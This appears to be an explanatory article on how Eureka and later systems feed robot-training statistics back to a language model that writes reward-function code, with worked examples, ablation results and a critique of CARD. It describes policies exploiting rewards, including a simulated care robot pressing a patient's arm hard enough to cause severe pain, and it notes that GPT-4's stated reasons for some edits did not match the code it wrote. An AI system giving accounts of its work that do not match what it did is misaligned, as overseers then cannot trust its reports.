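# Reward reflection: training statistics as feedback to language models that write reward functions

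## Reward functions written as code, and the score that judges them

Reward reflection is a way of giving a language model automatic feedback on the reward functions it writes. A reward function is the rule that scores a simulated robot's behaviour, moment by moment, while the robot learns a task. The language model writes this rule as code, a computer trains a robot controller on it, and the numbers logged during training go back to the model as text so it can revise the code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, along with a system of the same name built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A good deal of later work starts from that system.

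### Teaching an arm to open a drawer

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning driven by a numerical score, called the reward. In one of Eureka's test tasks, used here as a running example, a robot arm has to pull open a cabinet drawer. At every time step, the controller, called the policy, receives 23 numbers describing the situation and returns 9 numbers that move the arm. Its actions are close to random at first, but over many attempts the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

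All of this happens in a simulator, where a robot arm can move erratically without breaking anything and attempts can be repeated quickly. Ma and colleagues used Isaac Gym, which runs on graphics processors and makes policy learning up to 1,000 times faster.

The algorithm does not try to maximise the reward of any single moment. It maximises the return, a sum over the whole attempt:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t r_t$$

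Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the rewards are summed, a small reward that the robot can collect on every step may add up to more than a large one that it can collect only once.

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 when the drawer has slid past a set point and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward. It matches the task well, and it is often hard to learn from, because an arm moving at random will almost never pull a drawer that far. Nearly every attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless one. So designers usually write a shaped reward, which also pays for progress along the way. For the drawer, two natural terms are the distance between the hand and the handle, and the distance the drawer still has to travel. As code, with weights invented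 for the example:

```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, handle_pos, drawer_pos, target_pos):
    hand_term   = -norm(hand_pos - handle_pos)
    drawer_term = -abs(drawer_pos - target_pos)
    total = 0.5 * hand_term + 2.0 * drawer_term
    return total, {"hand": hand_term, "drawer": drawer_term}
```

Each named term is a reward component. The policy trains only on the total, but the function also returns each component so that the training program can log them separately. Eureka's instructions require this breakdown in every function written by the reward-writing model (the language model that writes and revises the code).

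### The reward design problem

The idea of judging a reward function by what it produces is older than language models. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) sought an evolutionary explanation of why animals find some things rewarding. They distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures the resulting lifetime of behavior by an evolutionary criterion or one chosen by a designer. They defined the best reward function as the one whose agent achieves the highest average fitness.

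Ma and colleagues adapt this to programs. Their reward design problem has four parts: a world $M$ (its states, its actions, and the rule by which actions change states), a space $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ that turns a reward function into a trained policy, and a fitness function $F$ that turns a policy into a single number. The goal is to find

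$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Read from the inside out, the formula describes choosing a reward function $R$, training a policy on it, and scoring that policy. It takes an expectation because training involves chance, so two runs with the same $R$ can give different results. In Eureka, the task is described in a short English text, the rest of the problem is specified in code, and the answer is a program. For the drawer task, $F$ is 1 if the drawer's position exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. Averaging $F$ over many simulated copies of the cabinet gives a success rate.

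The designer can only query $F$, submitting a trained policy and getting back its score. They can't tell from that score how a change to the code would have affected it, so testing each change requires another training run.

Singh and colleagues tested all 3,240 of their candidate reward functions in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, and the agent could not eat while thirsty. Each reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. The best one gave 1.0 and 0.5 for the two states without hunger, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. So although fitness gave no credit for water, the best reward function gave a little. Results peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 higher if it was not thirsty, and functions that made this difference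 much larger kept the agent well watered but lowered its fitness. A good $R$ therefore need not resemble $F$, and small changes to its numbers can ruin it. Nobody can test every possible Python program this way, so the search needs some source of informed guesses.

A high $F$ depends on the training setup as well as the reward function, including the learning algorithm in the middle of the formula, so the same code could do badly under a different setup. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in a version of the same food-and-water world, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. They then ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the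 learning algorithm had much the same effect in most of the pairs they compared. This is one toy world, and the size of the effect may well differ for a robot arm.

### What the designer wants, what F measures, what R pays for

For a simple task, the same phrase, "open the drawer", can describe the intention, the score and the reward, so the three are easy to confuse.

The intention is what the person had in mind, presumably that the arm should grasp the handle and pull the drawer open without damaging the cabinet. Most of that is never written down. $F$ measures whether a position exceeds 0.39. $R$ gives reward at every step for having the hand near the handle and the drawer near its target.

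An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward or a high $F$ without doing what the designer intended. Suppose the arm keeps its hand against the handle without moving the drawer. It collects the best possible hand term on every step, but $F$ stays at zero, which reveals the mismatch between $R$ and $F$. If the arm instead hooks the drawer with its elbow and rips it open, $F$ is 1 and the drawer term is excellent, though the designer didn't intend the arm to open it this way. $F$ can't reveal this exploit because the mismatch is between $F$ and the designer's intention.

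Both gaps occur in practice. In a second part of their work, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write reward functions for the food-and-water world. One participant reasoned that having neither hunger nor thirst is best (1.0), having both is worst (−1.0), and being hungry but not thirsty is tolerable (0.3). Each value is a sensible judgement of how good that state is, but the algorithm adds the values up across steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 on every step, while one that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1.0 for each thirsty step. The optimal policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat.

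One of Eureka's own tasks shows the gap between $F$ and the intention. The humanoid task asks for a simulated human figure that runs as fast as possible, and $F$ is the distance gained since the previous step, which does not depend on gait. Ma and colleagues concede that $F$ "may not fully align with human intent", and that for many open-ended tasks there may be no $F$. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, gives a more serious example, in which a simulated care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a machine-written reward scored well on the environment's own metric, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

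### Why anyone wanted to automate this

Before language models wrote reward functions, people designed them by hand, mostly by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports eight replies from researchers asked how they had designed the rewards in their papers on self-driving cars. All eight described writing down a weighted sum, training, looking at the result, and adjusting the weights or terms, then repeating this until the policy seemed satisfactory.

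Ma and colleagues also cite the survey by Booth and colleagues as finding that 89% of respondents called their own rewards sub-optimal. This figure deserves some caution, because the body of the published survey paper gives the 92% but not the 89%. No whole number of people out of 24 comes to 89%, so the figure must rest on a smaller base or some other way of counting. The general point does not depend on it, because the experiment with the 30 participants tested the quality of hand-written rewards directly. Of the reward functions they submitted, 53% failed to encode the task for at least some placements of food and water, meaning that the optimal policy under the submitted reward did worse at the task than the optimal policy under the plain sparse one. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions worked, but with the two in opposite corners only 14 did. Almost all the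 participants (97%) had shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the task from the sparse reward alone.

Some of these people were experts only in a loose sense. Seven were advanced undergraduates, a course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify, and each session lasted an hour. Still, they only had to choose four numbers for a grid of at most 36 squares. A reward function for a robot hand with dozens of joints can go wrong in many more ways, and each attempt takes longer to check.

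The case for automating the writing of reward functions is that the work is tedious and people are not especially good at it. Using a language model is certain to remove only the tedium. Whether the model makes fewer mistakes has to be tested, since it could make the same ones faster.

### The loop, and two jobs inside it

Eureka and related systems all use a version of the same loop. The reward-writing model reads the task description and the simulator's source code and writes several candidate reward functions. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each. The system scores the policies, picks the best, gives the reward-writing model some information about how it did, and asks for improved reward functions, which start the next round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a real round of this on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward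 functions, and the system trained a policy on each for a million simulated steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. The system kept the best reward function and reported how its components for reaching, pressing and centring had developed during training, and the model wrote a revised version. In the original Eureka experiments, each run had five rounds with 16 candidates per round, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for every task, for a total of up to 400 reward functions per task.

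The middle of that loop involves selection and critique. Selection is choosing which candidate goes forward to the next round. Critique is the information about that candidate that the reward-writing model reads before it revises the code. Eureka selects the candidate with the highest $F$. Its critique is the reward reflection, which reports the components as well as $F$ at a series of checkpoints (saved points in the training run). Ma and colleagues included the components because $F$ alone doesn't show why a reward function worked or failed. For example, the success rate is zero whether the arm never found the handle or found it and never pulled.

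Published systems often use different information to rank candidate reward functions and to give feedback to the model that writes them. CARD, a later system, gives the reward-writing model the benchmark score but never ranks candidates by it. RDA does not use $F$. Instead, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, examines frames of the robot in action and rates how far it completed the task. RDA uses that rating to pick the winner, while its feedback to the reward-writing model includes written comments. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, a person writes the comments and the system does not rank candidates.

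This makes systems hard to compare. Suppose a new method replaces $F$ with human choices between videos, adds written comments to the critique, and produces better robots than Eureka. The improvement could come from picking better candidates, from explaining their faults better, or from both, and the overall result doesn't show which. A clean test changes only the selection or only the critique. The 2026 comparison includes two recipes, ERA-U and ERA-S, that differ only in the signal that ranks candidates, so any systematic difference between their results comes from selection. ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating, while ERA-S uses the environment's own reward.

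## How training statistics become written feedback

A reward reflection starts as an ordinary training log. A short program turns the log into a few lines of text, and a fixed prompt surrounds those lines with instructions for revising the reward code. No person or second model comments on the robot's behaviour, so the information in the feedback depends on which numbers the program logs and what it averages them over.

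### From a training run to a block of text

Every candidate reward function returns the total reward and a dictionary of named components, as the drawer code does. During training, the simulator calls the function at every time step for every simulated robot. The training program stores the dictionary entries, $F$, and the episode length, which is the number of time steps an attempt lasts.

Each training epoch consists of gathering a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. The program samples the log at fixed intervals (every 300 epochs for a robot hand turning an object, every 100 for the humanoid) and prints about ten values for each quantity, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum. These three figures are calculated from more than the sampled values. For example, in a task where two robot hands pass an object between them, the highest sampled success rate is 0.25, but the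 printed maximum is 0.33.

The maximum also matters for selection. In the two logs that Ma and colleagues publish to illustrate reward reflection, the reward function's score equals the maximum of $F$ in its log, not the last value. A reward function can therefore be selected even if its policy did well only briefly and then got worse. The list of values would show such a decline, as it does in the object-passing task, where the success rate had fallen back to 0.03 by the last entry.

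Once all 16 candidates have finished training, Eureka writes feedback for the best one and ignores the logs of the other 15. The reward-writing model then receives the initial instructions, the best candidate's code, the lists of numbers and the revision prompt, and it writes 16 new candidates from that one input. The prompt omits earlier rounds because language models at the time could read only a limited amount of text. Ma and colleagues found that omitting them worked well in practice, but the model can repeat an edit that failed two rounds earlier because its input contains no record of the failure.

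Later systems keep more history. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward function in a tree, along with its score, log and the model's reasoning, and draws on other branches when it asks for a new function. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the best result so far and the previous round's result, and asks it to explain the difference. Both also send back the error message when a reward function crashes. Eureka instead relies on generating enough functions that at least one runs, and in the first round of every task, at least one of the 16 did.

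### What the numbers average over

The simulator trains many copies of the robot in parallel. Eureka computes $F$ separately for each copy, and each value in the feedback is the mean across copies at one checkpoint.

An average like this can hide large differences between copies. If the mean drawer position is 0.20, every drawer might be half open, or half of them might be at 0.40 and the rest shut. $F$ distinguishes these cases, because it would be 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. But nothing in the log links one component to another. If the hand term suggests that half the grippers are at the handle, and the drawer term suggests that half the drawers are open, these could be the same copies or different ones. If they are different, some arms are opening drawers without touching the handle.

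The component values are also amounts per step, not totals for a whole attempt. In the humanoid log, the posture component is $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the height of the torso, and its values are around 3.27. That fits a torso about 1.18 metres up at a single moment, whereas a sum over an attempt would run into the hundreds.

This matters because the policy maximises the sum. During that training run, the average attempt lengthened from 32 steps to 136. Ignoring the discount factor, the posture reward collected per attempt grew from roughly 104 to roughly 446, while the logged posture value stayed flat. The same text includes the episode lengths, so the reward-writing model could work this out, but it isn't prompted to.

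Eureka trains each intermediate candidate once and reserves its five repeat runs for the final reward function, so the feedback on a candidate comes from a single run, which may be lucky or unlucky. In one published example, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The success rate in the log for the benchmark's hand-written reward never exceeds 0.01, but Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 0.11 for the same reward, presumably from other runs.

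The reward-writing model never receives video or a record of what any single robot did. It learns about contact events, such as the gripper closing on the handle or the elbow hitting the cabinet, only if a reward component measures them. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), who introduced RDA in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, object that different failures can therefore look the same in the statistics, a problem that becomes serious when a policy exploits the reward function. Some later systems changed the input for this reason or to save computing time. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD as refining reward code from trajectories, without a full training run in every round.

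The definition of $F$ is missing as well. A script cuts the simulator's source code down to the part that computes the robot's observations, and $F$ appears only as a labelled list of numbers, whose label can be misleading. For example, for the hand that turns an object, the line labelled as a success rate climbs to 9.29 because $F$ in that task counts consecutive successes. For the humanoid, the line labelled as consecutive successes starts at −0.05 because $F$ there is the distance gained since the previous step.

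### Three rules for reading the log

In the revision prompt, Ma and colleagues ask the model to analyse each component before writing any code, and give three rules for doing so. They say little about why they chose these rules, but the reasons follow from how reinforcement learning works.

**The language model should rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate is always near zero.** When $F$ never changes, the model has nothing to compare the reward components with. For example, a steadily rising hand term may or may not lead to an open drawer, and the log would look the same either way. Adjusting the weights is then guesswork, and a different design has a better chance of producing a few successes to build on. The rule assumes that zero means failure, but in Eureka's quadcopter task $F$ is minus the distance to the target, so zero is a perfect score.

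**A component whose values barely change should be rescaled, rewritten or dropped.** The learning algorithm improves the policy by comparing the rewards that different actions bring, and a term that stays the same whatever the robot does doesn't help it tell those actions apart. A common cause is a badly chosen temperature. Many components have the form $e^{-Td}$, where $d$ is a distance and $T$ is a constant that Eureka calls the temperature. With $T = 20$, the reward is 0.00005 when a hand is 0.5 metres from its target and 0.0003 when it is 0.4 metres away, so moving closer makes practically no difference. With $T = 2$, the rewards at those distances are 0.37 and 0.45.

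A flat line can also be harmless. The robot may have satisfied the term from the first epoch, or the term may be useful because it is steady. If a fall ends the attempt, a fixed reward for every step encourages the robot to stay upright, and removing it could make performance worse.

**The model should rescale a component that is much larger than the others.** The policy maximises the sum, so a very large term tends to determine which actions score well, and the others have little effect. Strictly speaking, a term's influence depends on how much it varies, not on its size. The logged values can also differ from what a term contributes to the total. In the drawer code in the previous section, the dictionary holds the raw terms, and the function applies the weights of 0.5 and 2.0 only when it adds them up. The model has to read the log and the code together to see which term dominates.

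None of the rules includes a numerical threshold, so the reward-writing model determines what counts as "near zero" or "significantly larger". By contrast, the system in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) detects some patterns itself, such as high reward with low success, and adds a warning to the prompt.

### Reading a log: a constructed example

The code and numbers here are invented. Suppose the reward-writing model has written this function for the drawer task, with a third component for how well the gripper lines up with the handle:

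```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, handle_pos, drawer_pos, grip_angle):
    hand   = 20.0 * exp(-5.0 * norm(hand_pos - handle_pos))
    align  = exp(-30.0 * grip_angle)
    drawer = drawer_pos / 0.40
    total  = hand + align + drawer
    return total, {"hand": hand, "align": align, "drawer": drawer}
```

Training produces the following log, with six checkpoints. For simplicity, the summary figures cover only the listed values.

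```
hand:    [1.64, 9.80, 15.92, 17.75, 18.10, 18.21]  Max: 18.21  Mean: 13.57  Min: 1.64
align:   [0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00]      Max: 0.00   Mean: 0.00   Min: 0.00
drawer:  [0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10]      Max: 0.10   Mean: 0.06   Min: 0.00
success: [0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06]      Max: 0.06   Mean: 0.03   Min: 0.00
```

The success rate is poor, but it rises to 6%. The arm sometimes opens the drawer, which is a reason to keep the basic design, although a stricter reader might call 6% "near zero" and start again.

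The alignment term is flat at zero because the code sets its temperature to 30. At that setting, a gripper only 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) out of line earns 0.002, which prints as 0.00, and one 0.9 radians out earns far less. The term is sensible, but the arm can't learn from values this small. Lowering the temperature to 2 gives 0.67 at 0.2 radians and 0.17 at 0.9, a difference the algorithm can use.

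The hand term is about 180 times the size of the drawer term at the last checkpoint. Its value of 18.21 corresponds to a hand roughly 2 centimetres from the handle, so the arm has learned to reach it. The reward gives the arm little incentive to risk losing the handle by pulling, because slipping from 2 centimetres away to 5 lowers the reward by about 2.5 per step, while a fully open drawer adds only 1.

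A revision that follows these two diagnoses might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, handle_pos, drawer_pos, grip_angle):
    hand_temp, align_temp = 5.0, 2.0
    hand   = exp(-hand_temp * norm(hand_pos - handle_pos))
    align  = exp(-align_temp * grip_angle)
    drawer = 5.0 * drawer_pos / 0.40
    total  = hand + align + drawer
    return total, {"hand": hand, "align": align, "drawer": drawer}
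```

Holding the hand in a perfect position now earns at most 2 per step, and an open drawer adds 5. The weight of 5 is applied inside the drawer component, so the next log will record the term's weighted value.

The diagnosis could still be wrong. Perhaps the other 94% of arms press the gripper against the handle but never close it. No reward component measures whether the gripper closes, so the log would not show this fault, and the new code might fail for the same reason as the old.

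### Edits that GPT-4 made

Ma and colleagues show several kinds of edit to a single reward function for the hand that turns an object. One edit changes a constant, raising the temperature of the rotation term from 20 to 30. Another changes the form of a term. The original function added the raw distance $d$ between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping away from the object. The revision replaces $d$ with $e^{-10d}$, which increases as the fingertip gets closer. A third edit adds a penalty on the object's angular velocity (how fast it turns).

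Eureka lets the model freely combine changes to the reward's structure and weights in one revision. This is flexible, but when both change together, the next log won't show which change made the difference. Gao and colleagues use separate prompts for adding or removing components and for adjusting their weights. Liu and colleagues divide the reward into named modules and require the model to write a plan before any code. The model can add, delete, modify (change the code but keep the purpose) or rewrite (change both) a module, and must give a reason each time.

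The humanoid log shows how Eureka's rules work in practice. In the round before, GPT-4 had dropped a component whose logged values were all zero. It then wrote a function with two components, $e^{v}$ for forward speed $v$ and $e^{h}$ for torso height $h$. Training on it gave these results:

| Logged quantity | First value | Last listed value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity reward | 1.05 | 204.21 | 235.50 |
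| Posture reward | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| $F$ | −0.05 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 136.41 | 142.11 |

Two of the rules apply here because the posture term is flat and the velocity term is more than 60 times larger. GPT-4 wrote that the posture values were nearly identical throughout, and it changed the two terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$. It also added a penalty on the energy of the robot's actions. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

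The edit gave posture more influence relative to velocity, even though the new posture term is even flatter than the old one, because the velocity term shrank far more. The last listed values give an approximate speed and height at which to compare the slopes of the two terms. Before the edit, an extra metre per second added about 62 times as much reward as an extra metre of height. Afterwards, it added about 5 times as much.

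In other published examples, the code doesn't do what GPT-4's explanation claims. The clearest case is the object-passing task, where Eureka started from a reward function written by a person:

$$R_{\text{old}} = e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

Here $d$ is the object's distance from its goal and $\theta$ is how far it is rotated from the goal orientation. The rotation values in the log stayed flat at around 2.2. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component alone, but it halved the coefficient on rotation and raised the one on distance. Ma and colleagues report success rates of 0.33 for the old reward and 0.64 for the new one. The new reward probably did better because $F$ in this task checks only the distance, so emphasizing rotation less helped. The log pointed to a component worth changing,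 and GPT-4 seems to have changed it in the right direction by accident.

Something similar happened in the task where a hand turns an object. After the first checkpoint, the reward function's only component stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. GPT-4 would have rejected the component if it had applied the rule about flat components literally. Instead, it judged the component "mostly adequate" and kept it, which was probably correct. Each time the object reaches the target orientation, the simulator sets a new target, so the average difference between the object's orientation and the target needn't fall as the hand improves.

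GPT-4 then added a penalty for large angular velocities, but the penalty it wrote hardly affects the fastest spins. For any angular velocity $\omega$ above 5, the penalty is $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$, which is close to 1 just past the threshold but only 0.00005 at $\omega = 6$. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. This is weak evidence that the penalty helped, because each candidate had only one training run and the best of 16 was carried forward.

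GPT-4 also ignored a rule in the prompt when the rule didn't fit the case. In the kettle task, the success rate was near zero throughout, which under the rule meant rewriting the whole reward function. GPT-4 mentioned the low rate but kept all three components and changed their scales. One component rewarded bringing the spout to the bucket, but only when the fingers of both hands were close enough to their handles. The left hand's average met that condition at just one of the listed checkpoints. The revision kept the condition and raised the component's maximum from 0.5 to 5. Ma and colleagues list a success rate of 0.91 for the result, so a full rewrite might have discarded a sound design.

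The authors picked these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples can't show how often GPT-4 reads a log correctly. They do show that GPT-4's explanation of an edit is a poor guide to what the edit does. This is tolerable because Eureka selects only by score, so it keeps a muddled edit if the edit scores well.

### The case for listing the components

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for the feedback to include more than $F$, even if selection catches the bad edits.

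Credit assignment means working out which part of a design caused a result, which can't be determined from $F$ alone. In the constructed example, the component values suggest that the arm can probably find the handle, so the model can keep the reaching term's basic form and work on the rest.

The other reason is that a reward function's effect depends on the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues' food-and-water experiments showed. A careful reader can spot some faults in the code, such as a reward that grows with distance, but can't tell whether a particular algorithm with particular settings will improve a given term. Eureka doesn't tell the reward-writing model which simulator or learning algorithm Eureka is using, so the log is the model's only evidence of how they behave. This seems the stronger of the two reasons, because the model can't get this information by thinking harder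 about its own code.

The argument from credit assignment is incomplete because the log shows which components changed during training, but not which of them caused the success. Liu and colleagues try to address this by correlating each module's values, and the changes in those values from one point to the next, with the performance curve during training, allowing for delayed effects. They combine the result with the language model's own rating of the module to set its weight. This is more systematic than looking at lists of numbers, but correlation still doesn't show which module caused the success. In the drawer task, success means an open drawer, so the drawer term would rise along with success whether or not it had helped train the arm.

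When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the feedback and left everything else the same, Eureka's average score fell.

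## Experiments that take the component statistics away

A 2023 ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it does without it, found that performance fell by an average of 28.6% over nine tasks when the component statistics were removed. This is still the most direct evidence that the statistics help.

### Eureka with only F in the feedback

The nine tasks came with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy receives 4 numbers, to turning an object with a robot hand, where it receives 211. Ma and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the usual budget of five rounds of 16 candidates, with five independent runs per task. In the ablated version, the feedback contained only the values of $F$ at the checkpoints. This removed episode lengths as well as component values, and the rules for reading components would have had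 nothing to apply to. Eureka still selected the candidate with the highest $F$.

$F$ has different units in different tasks, so Ma and colleagues converted it to a human-normalised score before averaging:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\left|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\right|}$$

The three values of $F$ come from policies trained on the machine-written reward, on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and on $F$ itself, used as a sparse reward. A score of 0 means the machine-written reward did no better than the sparse one. If the hand-written reward beats the sparse one, a score of 1 means the machine-written reward matched the hand-written one.

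When the hand-written and sparse rewards do about equally well, the formula's denominator is tiny, so small differences in success rate produce large differences in score. One of Eureka's published reward functions for the drawer task has a score of 11.98. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the success rates of the hand-written and sparse rewards must have been within about 0.083 of each other, and each extra percentage point of success added at least 0.12 to the score. Suppose eight tasks score 1.5 and the drawer scores 12. If removing the component values lowers only the drawer's score, from 12 to 5, the average over the nine tasks falls by 29%.

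That example is invented, and Ma and colleagues' breakdown by task is some evidence against it. They report that removing the component values generally hurt performance, and hurt it more on robots with more numbers to observe, whereas the drawer task has relatively few. But they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 when they calculated Eureka's average improvement over human rewards, and they don't mention such a limit for the ablation. The 28.6% is therefore better evidence that the component values helped than of how much.

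Ma and colleagues report the best of five runs in their other experiments, but in this ablation they average all five, because an average better reveals a change in the language model's behaviour. The 28.6% therefore applies to a typical run. Someone who keeps the best of five Eureka runs might lose less without the component values, or more.

### Thirty-two first attempts

To test whether Eureka improves from round to round only because it tries more reward functions, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first attempts, as many as Eureka writes in two rounds, and kept the best without revising any. This did worse than two rounds of Eureka on both sets of tasks, the nine from Isaac Gym and the 20 that involve two robot hands.

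The two experiments answer different questions, as a list of what GPT-4 had in front of it when writing its later candidates makes clear:

| Version | Best candidate's code | $F$ over training | Component values and episode lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 first attempts | No | No | No |
| Feedback with $F$ only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full Eureka | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the effect of the component values and episode lengths. Comparing the top and bottom rows tests revision as a whole. That benefit could come entirely from the best candidate's code, which gives GPT-4 a good starting point even without numbers. Ma and colleagues don't report a version with the code but no numbers, so the value of listing $F$ is unknown.

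The 32 attempts may also have contained far fewer than 32 distinct ideas. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examines candidates that Eureka wrote in a single round for a four-legged robot called the ant. Two of them were essentially the same reward with different names for the velocity term. The paper examines only a couple of examples, so it doesn't establish how common such duplicates are. If they are common, part of Eureka's advantage over the 32 attempts comes from using a different prompt in the second round, and asking for more varied first attempts might close some of the gap.

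### How much of the difference could be luck

Ma and colleagues report the 28.6% without a margin of error, but a later experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka ten times on the ant task with a small, newer model, GPT-4.1 nano, in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. When they retrained policies on the ten final reward functions with new random seeds, the average speed was 5.55, with a standard deviation of 2.17 between runs.

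That is a spread of 39% of the mean. If the original runs varied as much, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 25%, so a 28.6% drop on one task could easily be chance. Averaging over nine equally noisy tasks reduces the standard error to about 8%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall result. The noise estimate comes from another model and another version of the simulator, and the calculation assumes that no single task dominates the average. It still suggests that the overall direction is more reliable than the pattern across tasks. The claim that component values matter more for complex robots depends on that pattern, because it comes from comparing a few tasks.

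Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, so the best of 16 is chosen partly by luck. The five repeat runs give the final reward function a fairer score, but by then lucky candidates have already influenced the later rounds.

The final score is also biased because, like selection, it gives full credit to a brief peak. For each of the five repeat runs, Ma and colleagues take the highest $F$ among ten checkpoints, then average the five maxima. Both versions of Eureka benefit, so the bias doesn't obviously favour either. It would distort the comparison if giving the language model component values tended to change how steadily its rewards train.

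### What a higher F can establish

Eureka uses $F$ to choose the winner of each round and includes it in the feedback to GPT-4, and Ma and colleagues also use it to measure the result. This overlap is not a problem when the question is whether component values help a language model raise $F$. Judging by the ablation, they probably do, within a budget of five rounds. Eureka might reach the same level later without them, so the result shows their effect on the speed of progress, and not necessarily on how far the method can go.

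The ablation doesn't measure whether the robot behaves as the designer intended. If the full version of Eureka produced a faster humanoid with a worse gait, the ablation would record an improvement. Component values might bring the robot closer to what the designer wanted, since they show the language model whether terms such as posture are being neglected. They could equally have the opposite effect, because if $F$ leaves out something that matters, a system that gets better at raising $F$ has more opportunity to sacrifice it. The ablation can't settle this because it has no measure besides $F$.

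How much this matters depends on the task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched videos of trained policies and rated how far each robot had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, but only 0.36 on Assistax, which simulates care robots, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid. Some of the disagreement comes from rating by video, which doesn't show contact force and is a poor guide to speed. Even so, a gain in $F$ is fairly good evidence that an arm has become better at opening drawers, but much weaker evidence that a humanoid has become better at running. The humanoid is one of the complex robots on which Ma and colleagues found component values most useful.

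### CARD: checking a reward function before training on it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, introduced CARD mainly to save money. CARD writes one reward function at a time and revises it twice, which takes three requests to GPT-4, compared with Eureka's 96. An ordinary program called the evaluator writes all the feedback, in three forms.

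CARD's process feedback is similar to Eureka's reward reflection. It lists the success rate, the attempt length, the return and each reward component at intervals during training. Unlike Eureka, CARD adds up each component over the whole attempt, so the feedback shows the total from a small reward that the robot collects many times.

To give trajectory feedback after training, the evaluator picks the attempts with the highest and lowest returns and prints the reward components and some of the robot's observations at intervals during each. Unlike Eureka's averages, these records show the language model which values occurred together.

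Preference feedback requires no new training run. The evaluator keeps recorded attempts from earlier rounds, some successful and some failed, and recalculates their rewards with the revised code. Ideally, every success should earn more per step than every failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar{r}(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar{r}(\tau), \qquad \bar{r}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

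Here $\tau$ is a recorded attempt and $|\tau|$ is its length. In practice, CARD accepts a reward function if it gets enough of the ordering right, with a threshold of 0.8. If the function fails the check, CARD skips training and gives GPT-4 the rate at which successes outscored failures and the details of two attempts.

Sun and colleagues compare average reward per step because an attempt often ends once the robot succeeds, so a long failure could collect more total reward just by lasting longer. But the learning algorithm maximises the total. Suppose one arm opens the drawer in 50 steps and earns 1.0 per step, while another hovers at the handle for 200 steps and earns 0.5 per step. The reward function passes the check because the success has the higher average. Ignoring the discount factor, though, hovering earns 100 in total and opening the drawer earns 50, so training on this function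 can favour hovering. The check can catch a reward function that gives failures a higher average than successes, but it misses this fault because averaging per step deliberately removes the effect of an attempt's length.

On 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD did about as well as Eureka or better, and on 10 of them it at least roughly matched rewards written by experts. It used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Eureka's search over 16 candidates per round therefore seems to use far more tokens than this level of performance requires, at least on tasks like these.

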